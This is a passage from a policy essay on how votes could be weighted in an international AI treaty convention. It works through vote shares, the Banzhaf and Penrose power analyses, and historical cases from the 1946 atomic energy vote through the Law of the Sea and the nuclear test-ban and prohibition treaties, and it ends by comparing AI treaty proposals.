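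Keeping pairs of states from blocking is harder. At a two-thirds threshold, the United States and China can block together once GDP makes up more than about 57% of the formula. If GDP and population count equally, they fall short by 1.5 percentage points, and one ally the size of Japan or Brazil would be enough. China and India can block together only if GDP makes up less than a tenth of the formula. A 57% threshold would keep every pair from blocking under any mix of GDP and population, but it would let a narrow majority write a treaty opposed by states holding 43% of the votes.

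With a 50% threshold, blocking takes a larger group. The United States, China, Germany and Japan produce about half of the world's output, according to Voronoi, so even if votes were weighted by GDP alone, those four together would have only about enough votes to block.

The EU's members would cast their own votes, but they often agree on a position beforehand. If votes were weighted by GDP alone and all 27 voted together, they could block a proposal that needed 85% of the vote without any other state's help, and one that needed two-thirds if either the United States or China joined them.

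The Coalition's plan to phase GDP out of the weighting would change these groups over time. If GDP and population started with equal weight, the American share of the vote would fall from 14.9% to 4.2% and the Indian share would rise from 10.5% to 17.8%. At an 85% threshold, India would gain its own veto when GDP's weight fell below about 19%. The United States would end with about a quarter of China's votes, so it would be hard to get an American president to sign the convention and harder still to get the Senate to approve it.

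Some of these results depend on very small differences. With GDP and population weighted equally, the United States has 14.85% of the votes and needs slightly more than 15% to block a decision at an 85% threshold. A revision to a few countries' GDP or a change in exchange rates could give it a veto. Without one, it could still block a decision with the support of a country as small as Sweden.

The shares also depend on who attends. If the convention met without the United States and China, as the Coalition originally expected, the others' shares would grow. With GDP and population counting equally, India would have 14.0% and the EU's members 18.9%. If GDP counted for slightly less than population, India alone could block under an 85% threshold. If the United States and China joined later, the other members' shares would shrink. A charter that used the same formula for later decisions would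 need to state whether members must recalculate the weights each time a state joins.

### Market prices or purchasing power

Measuring GDP at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for local prices, raises India's share of world output from 3.2% to 8.6% and lowers the American share from 25.5% to 14.6%. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) lists almost the same shares for 2025, with China at 19.6% and the United States at 14.6%.

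Whether GDP is measured at market prices or purchasing-power rates can decide who has a veto. If only GDP counts and the threshold is 85%, the United States can block alone at market prices but not at purchasing-power rates, which put its share of the vote just below 15%. China can block alone under both measures. If GDP and population count equally, purchasing-power rates give China almost twice as many votes as the United States. India, with 13.2% of the vote, could then block at the 85% threshold with the help of Japan, Brazil or Nigeria.

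If a decision needs two-thirds of the vote and GDP is measured at market prices, the United States and China can block it together when GDP makes up more than about 57% of the voting formula. At purchasing-power parity, that share would have to be more than about 92%.

Neither purchasing-power GDP nor market GDP is clearly the right measure. Purchasing-power GDP better reflects how people live. For an AI treaty, market GDP may be a better measure of the power that the Coalition's "geopolitical realism" is meant to recognise, since a country buys advanced chips abroad at market prices. The IMF uses a blend of the two. A convention would probably have to agree on a blend too, and each government would know exactly how many votes it would gain or lose.

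### Why a share of votes is not a share of power

The Banzhaf index measures a state's voting power, as distinct from its share of the votes. It is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who used it in the 1960s, though the British scientist Lionel Penrose had worked out the same idea in 1946.

To calculate the index, one lists every combination of states with enough votes to pass a decision. A state is "critical" to a combination that would lose without it. A state's power is the number of times it is critical, divided by the total for all states.

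Suppose that three states have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 51. Three combinations can pass it:

| Winning combination | Votes | Critical states |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

*A is critical 3 times, B once and C once. Power: A = 3/5, B = 1/5, C = 1/5.*

B has 49 times as many votes as C but the same power, because each can pass a measure only by voting with A. If the threshold rises by one vote, to 52, A and C can no longer pass anything together. C's power then falls to zero and stays there up to a threshold of 99, while A and B each have half the power. At 100 all three must agree, so each has a third.

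The same thing happened in the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner. From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in its Council, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Proposals from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. The other five members each had an even number of votes, so any group of them had an even total, either 12 or more or 10 or fewer. Luxembourg's single vote could never turn a losing group into a winning one, so it had no power in these decisions despite having far more votes per person than Germany.

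In the earlier example of five fishing states, with 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 votes and a threshold of 60, the Banzhaf index gives the largest state 44% of the power and the second largest 20%. The other three have 12% each, although their votes range from 8 to 15.

In an assembly of nearly 200 states, these oddities mostly disappear under a simple majority rule, because so many combinations of states can reach a majority. They still matter in a small founding group. The Coalition's first seven countries could easily include one whose votes never changed a result, and that country's government should do this calculation before it accepts the weights.

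The Banzhaf index treats every combination of states as equally likely. But governments have allies and rivals, and a state that always votes with a large neighbour has less influence than its score suggests. The index is therefore better for judging a voting rule before the issues are known than for predicting a particular vote.

### Penrose's square-root rule

Penrose also asked how many votes each country should have if every person in the world is to have the same influence. He argued that a country with a hundred times as many people as another should have only ten times as many votes.

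His reasoning has two steps. People first vote at home to decide their country's position, and the country then casts all its votes as a bloc. One person's vote at home matters only if everyone else is evenly split. If each of N voters is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, the chance of that is approximately:

*√(2 ÷ (π × N))*

In a country with a million voters, one voter's chance of deciding the country's position is about 1 in 1,250. In a country with a hundred million, it is about 1 in 12,500. The larger country has a hundred times as many voters, but each is only ten times less likely to decide its position. If the larger country has ten times as much power in the international vote, voters in both countries have equal influence on the result. A country's power should therefore grow with the square root of its population.

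Under this rule, India would have about twice the weight of the United States, although it has more than four times as many people. China, which has almost 120,000 times Nauru's population, would have about 340 times its weight.

Penrose's square-root rule is attractive to small countries, but its main assumption, that people's opinions vary independently, is doubtful. People in one country read the same news and live under the same government. If most Indians want the same thing from an AI treaty, the rule undercounts them. It also assumes that people vote on their government's position, which few do on any treaty and Chinese citizens cannot do at all. Strictly, the rule specifies how much *power* each country should have, and its weights would produce that power only with a suitable threshold and enough members.

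### Earlier schemes for the United Nations

Reformers have tried for decades to replace equal votes in the UN General Assembly. The American lawyer Grenville Clark and the legal scholar Louis Sohn set out one of the best-known schemes in *World Peace through World Law*. Like Penrose, they gave large countries more votes but fewer per person. They sorted countries into groups by population and gave every country in a group the same number of representatives (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, *The General Assembly*, 2020). China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States would each have had 30 of the 568 representatives, or 5.3%.

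The twelve largest countries, with 2,186 million people in 1960, would have had 240 representatives. The other 87, with 891 million people, would have had 311:

*2,186 ÷ 240 = 9.1 million people per representative. 891 ÷ 311 = 2.9 million.*

Clark and Sohn counted only population, because they thought other factors would involve "uncertain and invidious distinctions". They also had little choice, because comparable income figures did not exist for many countries. Those figures exist today, but the objection that using them would divide countries invidiously is as strong as it was then.

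The Binding Triad, which the American peace campaigner Richard Hudson promoted in the 1980s, uses each measure as a separate test instead of adding them up. A General Assembly resolution would become binding if the states in favour made up two-thirds of the members voting, contained two-thirds of the population and paid two-thirds of the UN's regular budget.

No state could block a decision alone, but each test would let different groups of states do so. Any 65 of the 193 members could block by number, however small they were, and China and India together could block by population. The United States and China together could block by budget, since they paid 22.0% and 12.0% of it in 2019–2021, just over a third in total.

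The Triad protects each kind of state better than a single formula does. If a formula adds GDP to population, supporters with a lot of one can make up for having little of the other, so a decision can pass against nearly all the rich countries or nearly all the populous ones. The Triad's three separate tests prevent that, but they also make it harder to decide anything. The United States and China could block an AI treaty whatever the rest of the world thought, which is the situation the Coalition set out to escape.

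Lopez-Claros and colleagues prefer a formula with three equal parts, which they adapted from the geographer Joseph Schwartzberg:

*W = (P + C + M) ÷ 3*

P is a country's share of the members' population and C its share of their GDP. M is its share of the membership, which is 1/193, or 0.518%, for everyone. C blends the two measures of GDP, partly to reassure developing countries that the choice of measure is not biased against them. With figures for 2017, the American share is:

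*(4.350 + 19.981 + 0.518) ÷ 3 = 8.283%*

China would have 12.0% of the votes and India 7.9%. Japan would be next with 2.5%, followed by Indonesia, Brazil, Germany and Russia with between 1.6% and 2.0% each. Britain and France would have 1.4% each. Lopez-Claros and colleagues consider this a good illustration of how irrational the Security Council veto has become, since three of the five countries that hold it would have less than 2% of the votes each.

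Replacing GDP in the formula with actual contributions to the UN budget raises the American share to 9.0% and lowers the Chinese and Indian shares to 10.3% and 6.4%. The smallest countries' shares hardly change, because nearly all their votes come from membership.

Under the main version, no country could block a decision alone, even if decisions required 85% of the vote. At that threshold, the United States and China could block together, as could either of them with India. The five largest shares total 32.7%, so blocking at a two-thirds threshold would take at least six countries. This result suits the Coalition's purposes much better than that of its own two-part formula, because the membership share divides a third of all votes equally among states, most of which are small.

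Lopez-Claros and colleagues do offer the large states some protection, suggesting that some sensitive decisions might also need the support of two-thirds of the representatives of the 19 most populous countries. Depending on how representatives voted, that could let a few large states block decisions together again.

### Objections to counting money and people

A formula that counts GDP gives people in rich countries more say than people in poor ones. If market GDP and population counted equally, each American would carry about six times as much weight as each Indian. Measuring GDP at purchasing-power rates would reduce this to three times. Lopez-Claros and colleagues acknowledge the argument that giving the rich a bigger voice because they have more money is "fundamentally unjust". They also worry that the formula could encourage governments to seek votes through faster economic or population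 growth, whatever this did to the environment.

One reply is that the countries with the largest economies pay most of the costs. This argument works for the UN budget or the Coalition's AI lab, where votes could be based on what each country actually pays. It is weaker for a safety treaty, because the main burden might fall on a few countries with large AI industries, or on everyone if the treaty failed. A stronger, practical reply is that the United States would have no reason to attend with only 4.2% of the votes. Supporters of the formula would do better to rely on this argument than to present wealth as a kind of merit.

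Counting population raises a different problem, because a government would get votes even for people who have no control over it. Under the population rule, China's government would get 17% of the votes on behalf of citizens who cannot vote it out of office. The American Constitution of 1787 did this in a worse form by counting three-fifths of the enslaved population when it allocated seats in the House of Representatives, which gave more power to the states that enslaved them.

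Supporters can answer that a treaty affects everyone who lives under it, including children and people without a vote, and that a government's one vote in the General Assembly does not depend on elections either. But the weighted rule makes the problem larger, because it gives a government more voting weight for each person it does not consult. Lopez-Claros and colleagues would address this by phasing in elections. National legislatures would choose the representatives for the first eight years. Voters would elect at least half of them for the next eight years, and all of them after that. An international board would have to certify each election before the winners took their seats.

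That is a principled solution for a world assembly sixteen years from now, but it would probably keep China out of an AI convention, since the Chinese government would have to hold free elections to use its votes. The Coalition's plan to have citizens elect a fifth of the delegates raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

Small states have the most obvious reason to object. Under the two-part formula, Nauru's share of the votes would fall from about half a percent to about 0.00015%. Adding the membership share would raise that to about 0.17%, a third of what it has now. The 129 members that pay the least to the UN could form a two-thirds majority today. Under the formula with a membership share, they would keep at least 22% of the votes from that share alone.

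Lopez-Claros and colleagues doubt whether equal votes are fair. The same 129 countries paid 1.6% of the UN budget. China and Nauru have one vote each, and Czechoslovakia's one vote became two when it split in 1993. They also think equal voting has weakened the small states' own position, because large countries are so easily outvoted in the assembly that they ignore it and handle matters elsewhere. They nevertheless kept the membership share, partly because small states would have to vote for the change and partly because minority perspectives can improve a decision.

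Small states reasonably fear domination, but a single small state has little power under any system. Small states need a rule that protects them as a group, such as the membership share or a separate count of states like the EU's. The Coalition's ratification rule counts states equally, so small countries could refuse a charter they disliked, but only after the large states had written it.

### The vote of 30 December 1946 with weights

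The same formula can show what weighted voting would have changed in the UNAEC, which approved the majority's report by ten votes to none with two abstentions. The figures for 1946 are poor because nobody had counted China's population properly and war had wrecked several of the economies. The weights below are therefore round estimates, given as percentages of the total for the twelve members, and they exclude colonies.

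| Member | Population only (a = 0) | GDP only (a = 1) | Half and half (a = 0.5) | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 | 47 | 30 | For |
| China | 49 | 9 | 29 | For |
| Soviet Union | 16 | 12 | 14 | Abstained |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 12 | 8.5 | For |
| France | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | For |
| Brazil | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | For |
| Canada | 1 | 3 | 2 | For |
| Mexico | 2 | 2 | 2 | For |
| Poland | 2 | 2 | 2 | Abstained |
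| Australia | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | For |
| Egypt | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | For |
| Netherlands | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | For |

Weighting the votes by GDP and population would hardly have changed the margin. In the actual vote, with one vote per state, ten of the twelve states (83%) were in favour and two abstained. With GDP and population weighted equally, the ten would have had 84% of the votes and the two that abstained 16%. The ten would have had 82% if only population counted and 86% if only GDP did.

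The report would have passed easily at 50% and at two-thirds, even if abstentions counted as votes against. Errors in the estimates would not change this. Even if the Soviet economy was twice as large as the table assumes, the Soviet Union and Poland would have had less than a quarter of the votes when weighted by GDP alone. Including the colonies of Britain, France and the Netherlands would have increased the majority, since all three countries voted in favour.

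If abstentions counted as votes against, the result under an 85% threshold would have been too close to call from such rough figures. With GDP and population weighted equally, the Soviet Union and Poland together would have had just enough of the vote to block.

The weights would have had a much larger effect on the balance among the states that voted in favour. The United States and China would have held 59% of the weighted vote, so at a 50% threshold they could have adopted a report that the other ten states opposed. The Nationalist government, which was fighting a civil war and lost the mainland three years later, would have cast China's votes.

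Weighting the votes by GDP and population would raise support for the Baruch Plan from 83% to 84%. The plan would still pass without the Soviet Union's consent.

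## Treaties adopted over the objections of major powers

In 1946 the majority adopted only a report. Later majorities adopted treaties on the law of the sea (1982), nuclear tests (1996) and nuclear weapons (2017), each against the wishes of a powerful state. The opponents could not veto these texts, but they could refuse to ratify them.

| Treaty | Vote on the text | In force | Main absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
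| Law of the Sea Convention (1982) | 130 to 4, 17 abstaining | Since 1994 | United States |
| Agreement changing its seabed rules (1994) | 121 to 0, 7 abstaining | Since 1996 | United States |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 158 to 3, 5 abstaining | No | Nine of the 44 states that must ratify |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 122 to 1, 1 abstaining | Since 2021 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

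### The Law of the Sea vote of 1982

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea covers most uses of the oceans, including navigation and fishing. The dispute was about Part XI, which deals with minerals on the deep seabed, outside any country's jurisdiction. Part XI declared these minerals the "common heritage of mankind" and created an International Seabed Authority to control mining. The Authority would also mine through its own company, the Enterprise. Like the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, the Seabed Authority was meant to run an industry that only a few countries could build.

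More than 150 countries had worked on the text since 1973, hoping to adopt it by consensus. On 29 January 1982, President Ronald Reagan set six conditions for American support (Reagan Library, 1982). One was that each state's role in decisions should reflect its interests and financial contributions, which is the usual argument for weighted voting. Another was that no amendment could take effect without the approval of the participating states, including the consent of the US Senate.

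The United Nations' *181st Plenary meeting* (1982) records that the attempt at consensus ended on 30 April. The Peruvian delegate, speaking for the developing countries' Group of 77, said the group would accept some late proposals that went further than it liked, but only if the conference adopted the convention by consensus. The conference's president, Tommy Koh of Singapore, then read out a letter in which the American delegation asked for a recorded vote. Canada urged both sides to reconsider a compromise drafted by eleven countries, and the American delegate said it deserved careful consideration. Koh replied that he wished the United States had been more favourable a few weeks earlier.

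The conference adopted the text that day. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Report on the Participation by the IOC Representative in the Eleventh Session* (1982) lists Israel, Turkey, the United States and Venezuela as voting against it. The 17 abstainers included the Soviet Union, Britain, West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands.

On 9 July Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. In this second statement (Reagan Library, 1982), he pointed out that the states that had voted no or abstained produced more than 60% of the world's output and paid more than 60% of the UN's contributions. He praised the navigation rules and most of the rest of the convention, but objected to the seabed rules, which would force companies to transfer technology, give the United States too small a role in decisions and let amendments bind it without its approval. He also acknowledged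 that seabed mining, the industry these rules would govern, was not yet commercially worthwhile.

Reagan's figures make it possible to estimate how a weighted vote would have gone. The 21 states that opposed the text or abstained had about a fifth of the world's people. If GDP and population had counted equally, and abstentions had counted as votes against:

*GDP in favour: less than 40%. Population in favour: about 80%. Weighted support: less than (40 + 80) ÷ 2 = 60%.*

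The convention would probably have passed at a 50% threshold, but it would have failed at two-thirds. Its supporters would then have had to bargain further with the industrial countries before they had a text. Because each state had one vote, they could avoid that bargaining in 1982, but they had to do it eventually.

### How the 1994 agreement changed the voting rules

The United States and three Western European countries made their own agreement on seabed mining in September 1982. Other states told the conference that the agreement violated the Law of the Sea Convention, according to the United Nations record. In December the British government told the UK Parliament (1982) that it could not ratify the convention unless the seabed rules became satisfactory.

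The convention needed 60 ratifications to enter into force and received the sixtieth only in November 1993. In the UN General Assembly's *101st Meeting* (1994), Malaysia and Mexico both noted that nearly all of the ratifications had come from developing countries. The majority had secured both adoption and entry into force despite the objectors, but the convention's seabed authority was about to open without most of the countries that had the money and technology to mine.

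The UN Secretary-General had begun informal talks in 1990 to bring these countries in. The talks led to the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which dropped compulsory technology transfer and the duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine, and rewrote the voting rules of the Authority's 36-member Council.

The Council now decides most matters of substance by a two-thirds vote when it cannot reach consensus, but a majority in any one of its "chambers" can block a decision. Three chambers have four members each: large consumers or importers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining, and major exporters. Developing countries elected to the other seats form the fourth chamber.

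*Two-thirds of 36 = 24 votes. A majority of a four-member chamber = 3 votes. So 3 members can defeat the other 33.*

The agreement reserves a seat among the consumers for the state that had the largest economy when the convention entered into force. That state is the United States, which would keep the seat even if China's economy overtook its own. It would need two allies in its chamber to block an ordinary decision. But the Council must approve changes to the seabed rules by consensus, so the United States could use its permanent seat to veto them, which met one of Reagan's main demands.

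The drafters also avoided the convention's slow amendment procedure. The new agreement overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict, and any state that ratifies the convention now accepts both. States that had already ratified the convention could sign the agreement and be bound a year later unless they objected. The negotiators had learned from 1982 that many ratifications were not enough without the most important countries. They therefore required 40 states to accept the agreement before it entered into force, including at least seven from a group of early investors in seabed mining, five of them developed countries.

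The UN General Assembly adopted the agreement on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Russia, which abstained, complained that the Authority would have no real work for at least 15 years and that nothing would stop its costs from growing.

The concessions won over almost every state except the United States, for which they were mainly designed. Most NATO members joined only after the 1994 agreement, and by October 2007 Turkey and the United States were the only members that had not joined, according to the US Senate's *Senate Executive Report 110-9*. The United States signed the agreement the day after its adoption, and President Bill Clinton sent both treaties to the Senate in October 1994 (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The Senate has never voted on them.

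American opponents still object to the voting rules. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement did not resolve serious problems with UNCLOS* argues that developing countries will always have a majority on the Council and that an American company could mine only if other governments approved. The first point is true but matters less than it did, because that majority can no longer pass a decision over the opposition of a chamber of industrial states. The Council also must approve any mining plan its technical commission recommends unless two-thirds of its members, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. The second point would apply to any international licensing body, whatever its voting rules.

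Forty-four years after the vote, the United States, the main holdout, may now start the deep-sea mining industry outside the system that the majority built for it. In September 2026 the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) announced a challenge to an American agency's decision to certify an exploration application from The Metals Company, which wants to mine in international waters. The company applied under an American law, not through the Authority. On 9 November it said it expected a decision on its exploration licence and its permit to mine by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

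### The test-ban treaty and its list of 44 states

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, decides everything by consensus, so any member could veto the text. India blocked the draft in August 1996. It objected that the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm by any date, and that it could not enter into force unless India ratified it. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said her country would not sign, "not now, nor later".

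Australia then took the same text to the General Assembly, where India had no veto. On 10 September the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it, and Cuba, Lebanon, Mauritius, Syria and Tanzania abstained. The change of forum took less than a month and is the clearest case of states avoiding a veto by moving a text to a body with a different voting rule.

But the text still contained the clause that India disliked, under which the treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. These are the members of the Geneva conference that had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on a list that included India, Pakistan and Israel, because they did not want to give up testing while those three remained free to test. The negotiators had therefore removed India's veto over the text, but any of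 the 44 states could still prevent the treaty from entering into force.

India and Pakistan, which both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, have never signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and neither has North Korea. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify it. President Clinton signed for the United States the day the treaty opened for signature, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Ratification required a two-thirds majority.

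Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. Its government argued that it was only copying the American position. It remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations running and promised not to test unless the United States did. Its withdrawal left 35 of the 44 ratifications in place. Under the American rule of 1787, nine states out of thirteen, 31 would have been enough:

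*9/13 × 44 = 30.5, so at least 31 states must ratify.*

A treaty with that rule would be in force today, but among the nine nuclear-armed states it would bind only Britain and France. The list of 44 protected the states that wrote it from being bound alone, but it also lets any government on the list keep the treaty out of force for everyone, whether that government acts from conviction or just neglects to hold a vote.

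The treaty has still had some effect. An organisation in Vienna runs more than 300 stations that monitor for nuclear explosions, and they detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. Apart from North Korea, no country openly tested a nuclear weapon in the 25 years after India and Pakistan did so in 1998. The treaty is probably part of the reason, although the five older nuclear powers had already stopped testing by 1996 and had data from about 2,000 earlier explosions.

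That restraint has become less secure since Russia's withdrawal. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve a nuclear explosion, but President Vladimir Putin told his officials to draw up proposals for possible Russian tests. In February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly setting off a small nuclear explosion in June 2020. China denied it, and the Vienna organisation reported that its stations had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such disputes, but only after it enters into force.

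### The treaty that bans nuclear weapons

In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to call a conference to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear weapons. The conference went ahead without the nuclear-armed states and nearly all of their allies, and it produced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

A UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, a NATO member that had attended at its parliament's urging, voted against, and Singapore abstained. The United States, Britain and France declared the same day that they did not intend "to sign, ratify or ever become party to it". The treaty needed ratification by any 50 states to enter into force, and did so on 22 January 2021. By the autumn of 2025 it had 74 parties, none of which had nuclear weapons.

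This treaty could not have passed in the kind of convention the Coalition proposes if the nuclear-armed states had taken part. Those nine states today have about 54% of the world's GDP at market prices and 46% of its people. If GDP and population were weighted equally, they would hold about half the votes, easily enough to block a text that needed a two-thirds majority.

Supporters expect the treaty to make nuclear weapons less respectable, as earlier treaties did with chemical and biological weapons, and to make the companies that build them harder to finance. They do not claim that it can disarm anyone by itself. They point out that in November 2022 the leaders of the G20, six of whose members have nuclear weapons, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible", five months after the treaty's parties had condemned nuclear threats in Vienna. It is plausible that the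 treaty influenced the G20, but Russia had been making nuclear threats over Ukraine all year, which would have given the other leaders enough reason for the declaration.

The treaty may have influenced investors in the Netherlands, the one country that voted against it. ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees, decided in January 2018 to sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons, citing changes in society, including at the international level. The campaign groups PAX and ICAN counted 338 financial institutions with significant investments in these companies in 2021 and 306 in 2022, but the money available to the companies rose from $685 billion to $746 billion over the same period. The remaining investors more than made up for those that left, so the treaty may have made the business less respectable without leaving it short of money.

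The treaty has had no visible effect on nuclear arsenals so far. Britain raised the limit on its stockpile two months after the treaty entered into force, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China's arsenal grew from 350 warheads in 2021 to 600 in 2025. Supporters reply that norms take decades to work. If so, the treaty's first years can neither confirm nor refute their case.

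### Why states keep vetoes

A majority can adopt a text, but it usually cannot force an outvoted state to carry it out. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, the economists Maggi and Morelli (2003) model this problem. Members repeatedly decide whether to take a joint action, such as a trade measure, that works only if every member takes part. An outvoted member can refuse and avoid the burden of that decision, but the others then stop cooperating with it.

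Suppose that three countries face a new decision each year. Joint action gives each country a benefit of 10. It costs a country either 4 or 18, with equal chances that do not depend on the others' costs, so each year a country either gains 6 or loses 8. If two countries gain and one loses, the group is better off by 6 + 6 − 8 = 4 and should act. If only one gains, the group loses 10 and should not. The best rule is therefore a majority of two. It also gives each country more on average than unanimity does:

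*Majority: (1/8 × 6) + (3/8 × 4/3) = 1.25 a year. Unanimity: 1/8 × 6 = 0.75 a year.*

The first term is the chance that all three gain. The second is the chance that exactly two do, multiplied by the average result per country, 4 ÷ 3.

An outvoted country can save 8 now by refusing to act, at the price of losing 1.25 in every later year. The choice depends on how much it values the future. Economists express this as a discount factor, δ, the value today of receiving 1 next year. The country complies if:

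*gain from defecting ≤ δ ÷ (1 − δ) × average yearly gain from cooperation*

*At δ = 0.9: 9 × 1.25 = 11.25, more than 8, so it complies. At δ = 0.8: 4 × 1.25 = 5, less than 8, so it defects.*

Majority voting holds in this example only if δ is at least about 0.86. Below that, the three do best by acting only when all agree. Unanimity produces fewer decisions, but no one has a reason to break them. In the model, δ is higher when governments are stable and when the organisation makes decisions often, because the next benefit then comes sooner.

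Maggi and Morelli find that if states will not comply with decisions made under the best majority rule, they will not comply under a higher majority either, only under unanimity. In an organisation of 100 states, raising the threshold from 60 to 90 votes would mean that states were outvoted less often. But an outvoted state would still gain just as much by refusing to comply, and the organisation would lose many useful decisions. The Coalition therefore cannot solve its compliance problem by moving from a simple majority to a supermajority.

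The model also fits the EU, where governments vote by majority on technical matters and keep vetoes on sensitive ones. If the outvoted country stood to lose 12 instead of 8 from one decision, it would defect even at δ = 0.9. Members with similar interests can use majority voting more easily because they gain more from working together. Payments to the losers also help. If the two winners in the example each gave the loser 1, its loss would fall from 8 to 6, and majority voting would hold at δ = 0.83 or above. However, the winners must be willing to pay, and if δ is low enough, no payment can sustain majority voting.

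Maggi and Morelli assume that every country is equally likely to end up on the losing side. The Soviet Union did not expect this in 1946. A country that loses 8 every time others act has no future gain to protect, so it will not obey a majority, however patient it is. Maggi and Morelli also assume that all countries are equally strong. If one country could instead earn 1 a year from its own programme after cooperation ended, cooperation would be worth only 0.25 a year more to it, or 2.25 in total at δ = 0.9, and it would defect to save 8. They suggest, without proving it, that when countries differ in strength the best rule may give a veto only to the powerful members, as in the Security Council.

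*Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (2020), by the economist Caro-Burnett, models an organization whose members are unequal. The best self-enforcing rule in the model is a system of voting weights, which under some conditions resembles the distribution of power in the UN. This result favors weighted voting in general more than it favors weights based on population and GDP. The paper finds that the best rule often gives votes to only some countries, because the weights serve to keep members cooperating rather than to represent people fairly.

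The theory describes members that meet repeatedly and can see who has defected, but a state drafting a treaty may face a single large decision, and a secret weapons programme can stay hidden for years. Both differences make majority decisions harder to sustain. AI could be an extreme case if a government believed that the first country to build a much more powerful system would no longer need the others' cooperation. That government would expect to gain a great deal from defecting and would place little value on later rounds.

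### When one holdout defeats a treaty

A treaty can work without a major power if its members benefit from complying whatever that power does. The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, but its parties destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines and cleared large areas of farmland. A farmer in Mozambique is safer as a result, even if Russia keeps its mines. The treaty worked less well for states that feared a country that had not joined. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave.

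A major power that has not joined a treaty may also follow its rules because they suit it. The United States has not joined the Law of the Sea but accepts most of it, including the navigation rules that Reagan praised. It supported the United Nations resolution on the oceans in most years, but abstained in December 2025, when the General Assembly adopted it by 166 votes to 1. The United States has less reason to follow the seabed rules, which would require it to give something up. A power outside a treaty can also easily stop following its rules, as the recent threats to resume nuclear testing show.

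Holdouts weaken a treaty most when it is meant to stop something they are doing. Seventy-four countries without nuclear weapons can promise never to have any, but they cannot dismantle an American or Russian warhead. Most countries that joined an AI treaty without the United States and China would be in the same position.

If a few of the members did have advanced AI projects of their own, the value of a treaty without one major power would depend on how dangerous each project was. Suppose that three countries each run a project with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a treaty persuades two of them to stop:

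*Before: 1 − 0.9³ = 27%. After: 10%.*

The treaty removes well over half the risk even though one country refuses to join. If each project instead has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same treaty achieves very little:

*Before: 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%. After: 90%.*

The more dangerous people think advanced AI is, the less use they should expect from a treaty that leaves out even one country able to build it. That country might slow down once its rivals had stopped, or it might attract their researchers and investors and build it sooner.

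## How other AI treaty proposals handle the veto

Others besides the Coalition are looking for an AI treaty that one country cannot wreck. One alternative is a complete draft treaty to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The research group Forethought has suggested an AI project run by a group of democracies and, separately, a short convention that the United States would call. Some lawyers want a broad treaty first and detailed rules later. Another route begins with an agreement between the United States and China, as the Coalition itself now proposes.

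None of these routes uses weighted votes to write the text.

| Route | Who writes the text | Who must ratify | Who can block enforcement | What happens to holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | Left to negotiation | Not specified | No single state, since any member may act alone | No AI chips, and possible attack |
| AI project of democracies | The founding states | Presumably the founders | Depends on the voting shares | Benefits but no vote |
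| One-month convention | Mainly the United States | Not specified | Not settled | No seat unless they pause their own AI work |
| Framework convention | All interested states | Members, and again for each protocol | Each state, by refusing the strict protocols | Possible loss of trade and benefits |
| US-China agreement | The two governments | Both | Either | Pressure to join later |

### The draft treaty against superintelligence

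*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has fifteen articles and was published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it with present methods. The treaty's drafters offer it as an illustration and acknowledge that they are not policymakers and do not know international law well.

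Members would ban any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, far fewer than leading models already need. They would also have to move every large group of AI chips into declared buildings, where inspectors would monitor how the chips are used. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Under one proposed AI treaty, an International Superintelligence Agency would run the system. Its Executive Council would have the same make-up as the UN Security Council, with the five permanent members and ten elected ones. On paper, no member would have a veto, which is what Baruch wanted in 1946. Eight of the fifteen votes would be enough to order a surprise inspection, and the country concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours.

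Some ways to obstruct remain. The inspected country must approve the inspectors, although the agency is supposed to keep lists of acceptable names ready. The Council also needs two-thirds of its members present:

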